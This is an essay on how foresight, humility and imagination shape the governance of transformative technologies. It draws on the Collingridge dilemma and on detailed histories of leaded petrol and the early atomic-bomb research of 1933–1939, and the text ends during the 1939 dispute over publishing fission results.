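# Foresight, humility and imagination in governing transformative technologies: AI compared with earlier cases

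## What foresight, humility and imagination mean in decisions about technology

Governing a technology means deciding whether people may build and use it, how fast it may spread, and who pays if something goes wrong. Governments, companies, scientists and courts make these decisions, nearly always before anyone knows what the technology will do. People who saw a danger early have sometimes acted on it and sometimes done nothing for decades, and some feared harms never came. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest technology to require such decisions, and the older cases are the best record of how they turn out.

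In 2001 the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, published a set of histories of hazards from 1896 to 2000. The agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on these histories, found that effective action usually came years or decades after the first credible warning, and in some cases more than a century after. Adequate information often existed well before regulators acted, but either it did not reach them or they discounted it. With asbestos, sulphur dioxide and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, decision-makers ignored even loud and late warnings for short-term economic and political reasons.

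Those findings have two possible explanations. The people in charge may have had bad habits of mind, such as overconfidence or a failure to imagine what was coming. Or they may have thought well enough but lacked a reason to act, the power to do so, or luck. If habits of mind matter, it makes sense to choose scientists and officials for better habits and train them in those habits. If incentives and power determine the outcome, it makes more sense to change liability law, regulators' budgets and who gets a say in decisions.

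### Three dispositions, and how each fails alone

A disposition is a stable tendency to think or act in a certain way. Rules, procedures and incentives can change what people do without changing their dispositions. Institutions can have dispositions too. For example, a ministry's staff may keep welcoming or resenting criticism through many changes of minister.

Foresight means forming explicit, checkable expectations about what a technology will do, and revising them as evidence arrives. In the 1960s the Swann Committee, a British expert group, examined antibiotic use in livestock and anticipated many of the later problems with resistant bacteria. The European Environment Agency found that nobody followed up the committee's concerns until the 1990s, so its expectations were not checked or revised in the meantime.

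An untested forecast can do more damage than no forecast. After BSE ("mad cow disease") appeared in British cattle in 1986, the agriculture ministry relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Officials kept citing the absence of evidence for transmission while nobody was looking for it. Researchers began to test the belief only in 1989, and eventually found that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

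Confident forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a trap in energy planning that the British technology scholar David Collingridge called the "hedging circle". To be safe, planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand rises to meet the forecast. The forecasters look accurate, and no one finds out whether smaller generators or better efficiency would have been enough.

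Humility means acting on the possibility that one's knowledge is incomplete or wrong, by inviting checks, keeping decisions reversible and listening to those affected. Suppose a regulator has no evidence that a new chemical is harmful, but knows that it will stay in the environment for decades. Restricting the chemical because any harm could last that long is an example of humility. It is also an example of precaution, which means limiting an activity before anyone has established that it does harm.

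Humility alone easily leads to delay, because there is always another study to run and asking for one sounds modest. The last of the twelve lessons in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* warns against "paralysis by analysis" and calls for action to reduce potential harm once there are reasonable grounds for concern. *Late lessons* also concedes that too much precaution leads people to give up innovations and lines of research.

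Imagination means thinking of outcomes, uses or institutions that past experience does not suggest. The economist Thomas Schelling described a failure of imagination in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He wrote that American planners thought of the force in Hawaii as a deterrent and forgot that a good deterrent also makes a good target. Schelling thought they made this mistake because a contingency that planners have never seriously considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no need to prepare for it.

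But imagination has no built-in limit. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental-law scholar Parson recalls the worry that collisions in new particle accelerators, at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, might set off an event that destroyed the Earth. A few experts thought this deserved serious assessment, while others thought it extremely implausible or impossible. The research went ahead after the assessments, and no such event occurred. Parson admits that this can be read as either good risk management or a lucky gamble.

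Fears of nuclear power are harder to judge. Parson puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero. For Chernobyl, in 1986, he gives roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer. He compares these with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. By those figures, predictions of nuclear catastrophe were badly wrong. But Parson also thinks that dread of a meltdown is part of the reason strict controls on reactors met so little political opposition. If so, the people who predicted catastrophe may have helped to prevent it, which would partly explain why their predictions now look wrong.

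### The Collingridge dilemma

Even someone with all three dispositions would face a problem of timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge pointed out that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that people can seldom do both at once. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

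Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that have grown up around it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

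Collingridge thought that attempts to solve this problem through better prediction were bound to fail. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". If such a decision turns out to be a mistake, people discover this quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it fast. In practice, as Genus and Stirling explain, this favours low fixed costs, several technical options maintained side by side, and many small units rather than a few large ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The drawback of flexibility is the loss of economies of scale.

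This makes humility a design principle, but the philosopher Croy found a weakness in it. Someone choosing the more corrigible kind of car in 1908 would have needed to know what it would cost to monitor air pollution, a problem nobody had yet thought of. Without some ability to predict, a developer cannot judge how much flexibility is worthwhile. It is also unclear which options to keep open, since every decision closes some and opens others. A developer in total ignorance might as well pick at random. But most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and full knowledge, so Croy makes the milder proposal that developers should include at least some corrigible options among those they pursue, and rely more on forecasts as these prove accurate. That seems right, and it means that humility requires some foresight and cannot replace it.

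Parson, with four more decades of experience to draw on, found the dilemma real but less strict than Collingridge had claimed. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, a new industrial process may give off pollutants whose spread and effects regulators already understand. The worst fights came when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, even in an old product, as in the 1950s, when they found that car exhaust was causing smog in Los Angeles. In these cases, scientists disagreed in good faith, industries with money at stake joined the argument, and existing laws often did not fit. Parson placed artificial intelligence in another difficult group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each is a loose collection of capabilities under a single name. Much of the harm depends on how people use them, so a law defined by that name can easily fail to address the harm.

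### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How far foresight can reach depends on what kind of not-knowing people face. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and the odds. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the odds. Under ignorance, there are outcomes that nobody has thought of. The European Environment Agency attached dates to its examples:

| State | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
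| Risk | Asbestos dust and lung disease, from 1965 | Eliminate exposure |
| Uncertainty | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | Reduce exposure without waiting for the odds |
| Ignorance | CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) and the ozone layer, before 1974 | Monitor widely, treat persistence as a warning sign, avoid depending on one technology |

The Agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance until 1959 and of risk from 1965, because knowledge of the danger grew while the dust stayed the same. The Agency also distinguishes what no one in society knows from what someone knows but decision-makers do not. Better communication can remedy the second kind of ignorance, but the only defences against the first are research and enough variety in technologies for society to survive a surprise.

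Not everyone accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* outlines the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that policymakers almost always have some probabilities, if only subjective ones, and should use them even if they are shaky, provided they are the best available. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but it applies less well to ignorance. A forecaster can reserve five per cent for "something nobody has thought of", but nobody can use that number to work out where to look.

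Schelling called this difficulty an impossibility theorem in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling's solution was to involve other people, so imagination, on this account, depends partly on who takes part. In a war game, one player acts as a Russian leader and another as a terrorist, and they make moves that the rest did not expect. When they discuss the game afterwards, a player may learn that a message meant to reassure had the opposite effect.

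### Habits for institutions and virtues for people

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, came to a similar view of humility. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) argued that modern states had devoted great ingenuity to "technologies of hubris", her term for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Experts who rely on these methods focus on what they can measure and become overconfident that they have covered everything. The methods also exclude people who cannot put their objections in technical terms, and hide value judgements inside the calculations. Experts seldom use them to question their own starting assumptions. For example, Jasanoff noted that toxicologists kept refining their tests while still assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time.

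She wanted to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility". The phrase covers procedures, but she describes them better as "institutionalized habits of thought", which comes close to a disposition held by an organisation. She organised these technologies around four focal points, each with a plain question.

Framing concerns what the purpose is. Officials who frame chemical safety as a matter of single substances will never learn about mixtures, however good their laboratories are. Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Analysts sort people into groups such as the "maximally exposed" and leave out the history, place and social ties that affect how well someone copes. Distribution concerns who benefits. Jasanoff complained that governments bring in ethics committees at the end of the process to reassure the public. When the agricultural company Monsanto looked likely to acquire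 a technique for making seeds sterile, there was no proper forum for asking how it would affect poor farmers, so an activist group ran a worldwide campaign and forced the company to back down.

She was most sceptical about learning, which concerns how we can know. After gas from a US-designed plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal, in India, in 1984, the chemical industry learned the lessons that suited its existing assumptions. It improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but no one developed a method for judging the danger of moving a plant between very different industrial cultures.

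Jasanoff believed that wider public involvement would improve the answers to her questions, though she knew that it can come too late to matter and that openness sometimes inflames a dispute. She called her four points untested. The essay describes many failures that governments might have caught by asking her questions, but hardly any governments that asked them and did better.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, Jasanoff blamed failures of planning on a lack of humility. The sharpest objection came from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who replied in Boston Review's *The Contours of Ignorance* that some ignorance is a choice. She argued that planners had left out or underweighted political polarisation, public trust and vaccine hesitancy, all of which they could have studied. In her view, calling for humility about such gaps excuses people for not knowing what they could have known. Jasanoff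 answered in *Final Response* that planners had framed the problem wrongly, because they kept trying to fill gaps in biology and ignored the politics in which their decisions would take effect. Their views overlap, since both wanted planners to look at society as well as the virus. But Pamuk's warning still holds, and when planners say they could not have known something, someone should check that claim against the evidence.

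The philosopher Shannon Vallor starts with individuals, arguing in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that a future worth wanting will take better humans as well as better technologies. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her reasoning begins with what she calls "acute technosocial opacity". New technologies, especially in combination, have effects so hard to foresee that neither calculating consequences nor laying down moral rules gives much guidance. She therefore turns to good judgement, which people acquire by practice. She draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe that practice, which includes habit, self-examination and attention to what matters morally in a situation. Her twelve virtues include humility, as well as courage, justice, honesty, flexibility and what she calls "technomoral wisdom".

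The reviewer found the case for cultivating virtue persuasive but its content thin. Vallor admits that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like in practice. Virtue also needs trusted examples and communities that recognise them, and technological change has been breaking up such communities for generations. Croy's point about Collingridge applies here too. Even a wise official needs some estimate of what a reactor will do before licensing it. Whether anyone can teach these traits is a separate question that needs experiments.

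### The case for incentives

Many people who study these histories would say that decisions about technology depend on what people's positions reward, not on their character. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. Even a wise executive answers to shareholders, and a firm that drops a profitable product out of caution may lose the market to a rival.

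The record gives this view a good deal of support. The European Environment Agency published the second volume of its histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. According to a summary by PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, the volume found that some companies hid or ignored evidence of danger for short-term profit, and that some scientists played down risks, at times under pressure from vested interests. One chapter argues for more humility but concedes that societies seem to have a limited capacity to forestall disasters when powerful interests oppose action.

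Incentives may produce what looks like a disposition. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable and political pressure pushes officials towards higher estimates. The officials look overconfident to an outsider, but they are optimistic because they are rewarded for it. Circumstances can also produce restraint. Parson attributes the successful control of some risky biological research largely to its setting, in which public funders could attach conditions and the researchers formed a network small and close enough to make a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, practicable.

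Critics of Jasanoff and Vallor have made similar arguments. In *Reaping What We Sow*, published in Boston Review, Jay Kaufman blamed America's failure in the pandemic on an obsession with individual freedom and a weak commitment to public health rather than a lack of humility. Writing at A Future Worth Thinking About, a reviewer of Vallor's book noted that some people profit from the current lack of reflection, and that philosophers would need far more power to change that.

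This argument is strong but incomplete. It explains little about failures caused by ignorance. Before 1974 no manufacturer had a motive to hide what CFCs did to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it. The argument also explains typical cases better than exceptions. Five of the histories in the second volume show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings, and only the details of those cases can show whether the incentives were different or somebody resisted them. Somebody also had to think of the liability rules, independent regulators and conditions on research grants that shape incentives, and then argue for them.

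### Four questions for every case

The European Environment Agency asked the contributors to its histories four questions: when the first credible warning came, what regulators did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed, and what lessons to draw. The contributors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer. Distinguishing dispositions from incentives requires slightly different questions.

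1. When did the first credible warning come, and what did it miss? An early warning, for this purpose, is the first credible public or official statement that a technology may cause a specific serious harm. Asking what it missed is a guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

2. Who showed which disposition? The evidence has to be what people wrote and did at the time, such as a dated forecast, an invitation to critics or a decision they left open to reversal. A good outcome does not prove good judgement.

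3. How long did action take? A long delay may mean a false negative, a real hazard that people did not act on in time. Speed is no proof of success either, because the action may be a false positive, precaution against a hazard that later proves absent.

4. What else could explain the outcome? A cheap substitute, a weak industry, a war or plain luck may do the work that admirers credit to wisdom. The best evidence for a disposition comes from people who faced much the same incentives and acted differently, or from someone who acted against their own interest.

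## Leaded petrol, 1921–2021: a correct warning that was overruled

On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tested a new additive called tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound that dissolves in petrol. The test engine immediately ran more quietly and with more power. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* recounts how General Motors hurried the additive to market under the name "Ethyl", although lead was a well-known poison.

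Car engines of the time wasted about 95 per cent of the energy in their fuel. A petrol engine gets more work out of each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before a spark ignites it. The engineers' problem was that ordinary petrol burned 60 or 70 times too fast under high compression, with an audible "knock" that could damage the engine.

In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, who led the research, described the search for a cure for engine knock. Iodine stopped the knock at about 3 per cent of the fuel and aniline at about 2 per cent, but nobody could get enough of either. His team worked through the elements by atomic weight and arrived at lead, which stopped the knock at roughly one part in 1,300. The lead left deposits on the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound that kept the engine clean by carrying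 the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

### Warnings before and after the first sale

The first official warning came in October 1922, before sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923. William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy roads. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the responsible division objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's own data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked DuPont's chairman about the risk. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the discovery, replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that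 the average street would have no detectable lead.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, because a private study would have convinced nobody. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By the summer of 1924, General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts. Soon afterwards the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, gained the right to approve them. Bureau staff even avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters.

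In late October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and severely poisoned 35 more, some of whom hallucinated. At a DuPont plant in the same state, where reporters found more than 300 cases of poisoning, workers spoke of the "House of the Butterflies" because so many of them snatched at imaginary insects. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the deaths across the industry at 17 or more. Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, but he blamed careless workers for the poisonings and washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

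The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. Scientists at Harvard and elsewhere objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming brought together industry representatives, scientists and trade unionists in Washington on 20 May 1925. Ethyl had already suspended sales. Cumming opened the meeting by admitting that no federal law allowed him to stop the sale of such a product, even if it proved harmful.

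The companies' speakers said that the deaths had come from the concentrated compound, that ventilation and discipline had nearly solved the problem in the factories, and that motorists would be exposed only to traces. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who monitored the plant workers for the industry, told the meeting that it was wrong to discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinions", but that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would make the country's oil last longer.

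Some evidence supported them. Henry Vaughan, a Detroit health official, reported interviews with 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid for an average of 11 months, and could trace no illness to either. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department had written to health commissioners across his state. The fuel had been on sale for 27 months, and none of the commissioners who replied knew of anyone it had made ill.

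Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, responded by calculating that a man who breathed the air of a busy street for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. He based this on his measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets and the amount of lead an engine would emit for every litre of that gas. He used an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in the long run, and many people already had lead in their bodies from paint or printing. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. He wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed.

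Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and one of the country's foremost experts on lead, said an employer could control conditions in a factory, but she doubted anyone could control them across a whole country. She also refused to believe that only lead would stop engine knock. During the war, she said, a solvent in the coating of British fighter planes had killed 12 workers, and British chemists had found a replacement even though the country urgently needed aircraft.

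Henderson predicted that year that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". He was right, and Aub's figure turned out to be too low. By 1973 American cars were emitting 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. But the critics worried most about garage workers and crowded streets, and mostly expected lead poisoning that a specialist could diagnose. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, came closer to describing the eventual harm when he said the problem was to distinguish health from "something a little less than good health". When no epidemic of obvious poisoning followed, it was easy to conclude that the critics had been wrong.

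### A study of 252 men

The meeting asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to report by 1 January if possible and use only public money. They examined 252 men. Among drivers, 77 used leaded petrol and 36 did not. Among garage and filling-station workers, 57 handled it and 21 did not. The other 61 worked in two factories with heavy lead dust and were used as a comparison for serious exposure. The committee found that some men had stored a little lead in their bodies, but it saw "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol if it was properly regulated.

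This was a weak test for a slow poison, because the drivers had used the fuel for about two years and the committee studied working men, not children. It could also have missed men whom the fuel had harmed. They might already have left their jobs, as the full report concedes in a passage filed with the *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*. The investigators tried to make up for this by asking each man in confidence about rumours of injuries.

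The committee knew it had established little. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many of its members thought the study "half baked". The committee warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease. It urged Congress to fund continued research.

David Edsall, a Harvard dean, said at the conference that the evidence made a hazard perfectly clear, and that only a long and careful study could reveal its size. He then joined the committee, and the U.S. Public Health Service printed his name with six others under the committee's report. These positions are consistent because much depended on the question being asked. A hazard of unknown size is a good reason to keep a product off the market until someone has measured it, but a poor reason to ban a product that its makers are entitled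 to sell.

Congress never funded the research. Kehoe argued that because there was no sign of immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies. The Surgeon General's proposed regulations covered factories, mixing plants, distribution and garages, but not street exhaust.

### Kehoe's rule and the people who could have challenged it

From then on, leaded petrol counted as safe until someone showed that it did harm. That rule works only if somebody independent has the money and skill to look for harm. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont set up a laboratory for Kehoe in Cincinnati with an initial $130,000. The European Environment Agency found that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. In *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, Kovarik describes the industry-funded scientists as guardians of the criteria for harm.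 Competitors could not use advertising to warn the public either, because in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to stop calling the fuel dangerous.

Kehoe had data but misinterpreted it. In 1925 he tested men from an employment office in Columbus, Ohio, who had no known contact with lead, and found that they excreted as much lead as exposed workers did. Edsall and Aub told him that his methods must be wrong because normal people excreted no lead. He later found lead in the people, food and utensils of a farming village outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead was a natural part of human life, that the body got rid of it as fast as it came in, and that small amounts did no harm.

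His measurements were probably better than his critics acknowledged. But lead from mines, pots and paint had reached practically everyone, so he never had an uncontaminated group for comparison. He mistook pollution for natural lead levels, and someone outside medicine was the first to prove it.

### Clean samples and children's teeth

Clair Patterson was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old. During that work, stray lead kept contaminating his samples, which forced him to take extraordinary precautions and led him to ask where it came from. Looking for material that modern industry had not touched, he and his colleagues brought up tuna from deep in the Pacific, examined mummies from before the Iron Age, and cut Greenland ice cores into datable slices, each of which showed how much lead was in the air when the snow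 fell. By the European Environment Agency's account, they showed that people now carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson told a Senate hearing in 1966 that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry and transport emitted millions.

In a 1965 paper, Patterson proposed calling present levels of lead "typical" and reserving "natural" for levels before pollution. Kehoe reviewed it at the journal's request and recommended publication so that others could demolish it, complaining that Patterson had no concept "of the depth of his ignorance". Patterson also turned down research money from Ethyl. He then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his institute asked his department's chairman to fire him.

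Patterson had shown that everyone was contaminated with lead. He suspected that it was also slightly poisoning everyone, but ice cores could not show whether it was. The evidence came after 1970, when the federal government began to fund research on lead in children. Herbert Needleman, a public health scientist, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead as they grow, so they also show past exposure. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of intelligence and behaviour, scoring about five IQ points lower on average.

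The industry called this small. It may be for one child, but lowering the average by five points roughly doubles the number of children with severe impairments and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones. A fairer objection, which British government advisers were still making in 1988, was that a correlation cannot prove cause. Needleman co-wrote the European Environment Agency's account of the affair, so he is not a neutral source, but later work supported him. A pooled analysis of seven groups of children found that a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points. In the 1960s, the US threshold for concern was 60 micrograms per decilitre.

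### The phase-out, 1972–2021

General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters, to meet the limits on exhaust fumes in that year's Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, needed to get rid of it. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still pressed for a separate rule on health grounds, because lead could come back if someone found a substitute for platinum. The EPA issued the rule in 1973, 51 years after Clark's letter. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeal court upheld the rule, because the Clean Air Act was a "precautionary statute" under which regulators should act before harm occurred.

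The United States completed its phase-out of leaded petrol in 1995. Germany had capped the lead in petrol in 1972 and cut it sharply in 1976, and the European Community required its members to offer unleaded petrol by October 1989. Poorer countries took longer. In 2010 two former executives of Octel, a British manufacturer of the lead additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep it in use. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

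The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. In a 2002 study cited by the European Environment Agency, Grosse and colleagues estimated that the resulting gain in IQ would add between $100 billion and $300 billion in productivity for each year's births in the United States. Each step of the calculation rests on an estimate, and manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans and house paint in those years. The figure is therefore only a rough measure of the damage from leaded petrol, but even a small fraction of it would be a very large cost for making engines quieter.

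### Whether humility would have been enough

There was clearly foresight in 1925, and the scientists were, on the whole, humble. The committee listed the limits of its study, named the kind of harm it might have missed and asked for further research to check for it. But it could not make anyone do that research, and sales resumed regardless of whether anyone did.

Incentives explain more. Hayhurst told the conference that Ohio had no reports of leaded petrol harming the public or filling-station workers. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. He had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who thought lead had "no business in the human body", but feared that progress could not survive the restrictions this implied. He understood the danger and gave way, so more humility about the science would not have changed what he said in public.

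People who faced similar temptations still behaved very differently, which is good evidence that dispositions are real. The company had approached Henderson too, in 1922. He insisted on freedom to report whatever he found, and the company dropped the matter. He later lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil. But Henderson's integrity did not keep lead out of petrol, and it left the research to people who accepted the industry's terms.

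Alcohol was a known alternative to lead, although Kettering and Midgley insisted publicly in April 1925 that no other known material would do the job. In 1921 Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the blend to a meeting of engineers. Kettering told the May conference that alcohol allowed high compression without knock. Writing for the European Environment Agency, Kovarik adds that some two dozen industrial countries were already using other additives, mostly alcohol, and that in an unpublished government test in 1933 a 20 per cent alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

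Supply was a harder problem. Kettering expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of petrol in 1926. A 20 per cent blend would have needed three billion gallons of alcohol, whereas a few cubic centimetres of the lead compound could treat a gallon of petrol. Midgley had estimated that making alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. In the 1930s a blend called Agrol reached 2,000 filling stations at the same price as leaded petrol, but it cost dealers a penny more to handle, and its plant closed by 1939. Ethyl made things worse by barring dealers who sold alcohol blends from wholesaling its own product, until the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1940. Alcohol was therefore workable but more expensive, and a ban on lead would have given refiners a reason to make it cheaper or to improve petrol in some other way. C.-E. A. Winslow, a member of the committee, proposed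 continuing the search for alternatives, but the committee left his proposal out of its final report.

The later history suggests that the burden of proof and the source of research money were the main causes of delay. Needleman published his results nine years after public funds became available. The EPA won in court because Congress had passed a law that let it act on a risk. Britain and Germany are roughly comparable, since by 1971 both governments had received scientific advice to limit lead. Germany acted quickly and on schedule, while Britain, home to Europe's largest additive plant, postponed its cuts.

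Henderson also saw the institutional problem. He told the 1925 conference that if petrol were a food, the government would already have had the power to intervene, and he called this gap in the law far more important than the question of tetraethyl lead. He proposed that Congress give a federal body the authority to investigate new substances and advise on them before the next such case arose, but the final resolution did not mention the proposal.

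## The atomic bomb, 1933–1954: scientists who foresaw it and did not control its use

Many of the people who warned about the atomic bomb also helped to build it, whereas in the dispute over leaded petrol the critics and the manufacturers were on opposing sides. A few physicists expected the bomb years before governments did, persuaded those governments to take it seriously, and foresaw an arms race before the first bomb had exploded. They had much less influence over how it was used.

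### A chain reaction on paper

People had been speculating about atomic energy since the discovery of radioactivity. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of this speculation, including a remark by the chemist Frederick Soddy in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" and might need only a detonator. In *The World Set Free*, a novel written in 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that so favored whoever struck first that the world had to form a single government to control them. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, disliked such speculation, and in September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that talk of power from atoms was "moonshine". He had good reason, because in the experiments he knew, physicists spent far more energy firing particles at nuclei than they got back from the few that hit.

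Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He had read Wells the year before. By his later account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection. If the nucleus of some element split when struck by one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, which would give off four neutrons, and so on. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that getting a useful amount of energy means scaling up from a single nucleus by more than 20 orders of magnitude. About 70 doublings are enough, and in a large enough lump of the right material they would happen almost instantly.

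Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a 1935 letter in which Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected a cool response, because it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 45 years later.

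The leading British physicists were cool toward Szilard's idea, with good reason. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, went over the patent with Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* and called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilard did not know of any nuclear reaction that would do what he wanted. His patent included unstable particles and reactions that would have released no energy, and he planned to start his search about 15 elements away from uranium. Wellerstein thought there was no good reason in 1934 to believe the idea would work. By December 1938 Szilard had come to the same conclusion and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He reversed that decision within weeks, when he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

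In 1934 Szilard could say only that a bomb was possible if a certain kind of reaction existed, so the British had not ignored a credible warning. Five years of thinking about it gave him a head start once such a reaction was found.

### The attempt at secrecy in early 1939

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, became public in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons, or how many. Szilard, by now in New York, wanted physicists to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" when Szilard raised it.

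When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later said he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unproven effect, an approach that can make scientists slow to guard against danger, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

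On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he rightly suspected of working on the problem. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing and that a cable would follow if they agreed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

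By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission released neutrons, roughly two per fission. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi to argue for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted being outvoted and asked the journal to delay publication.

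Then the group learned that the French had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his results too, because otherwise they would see his work without sharing theirs.

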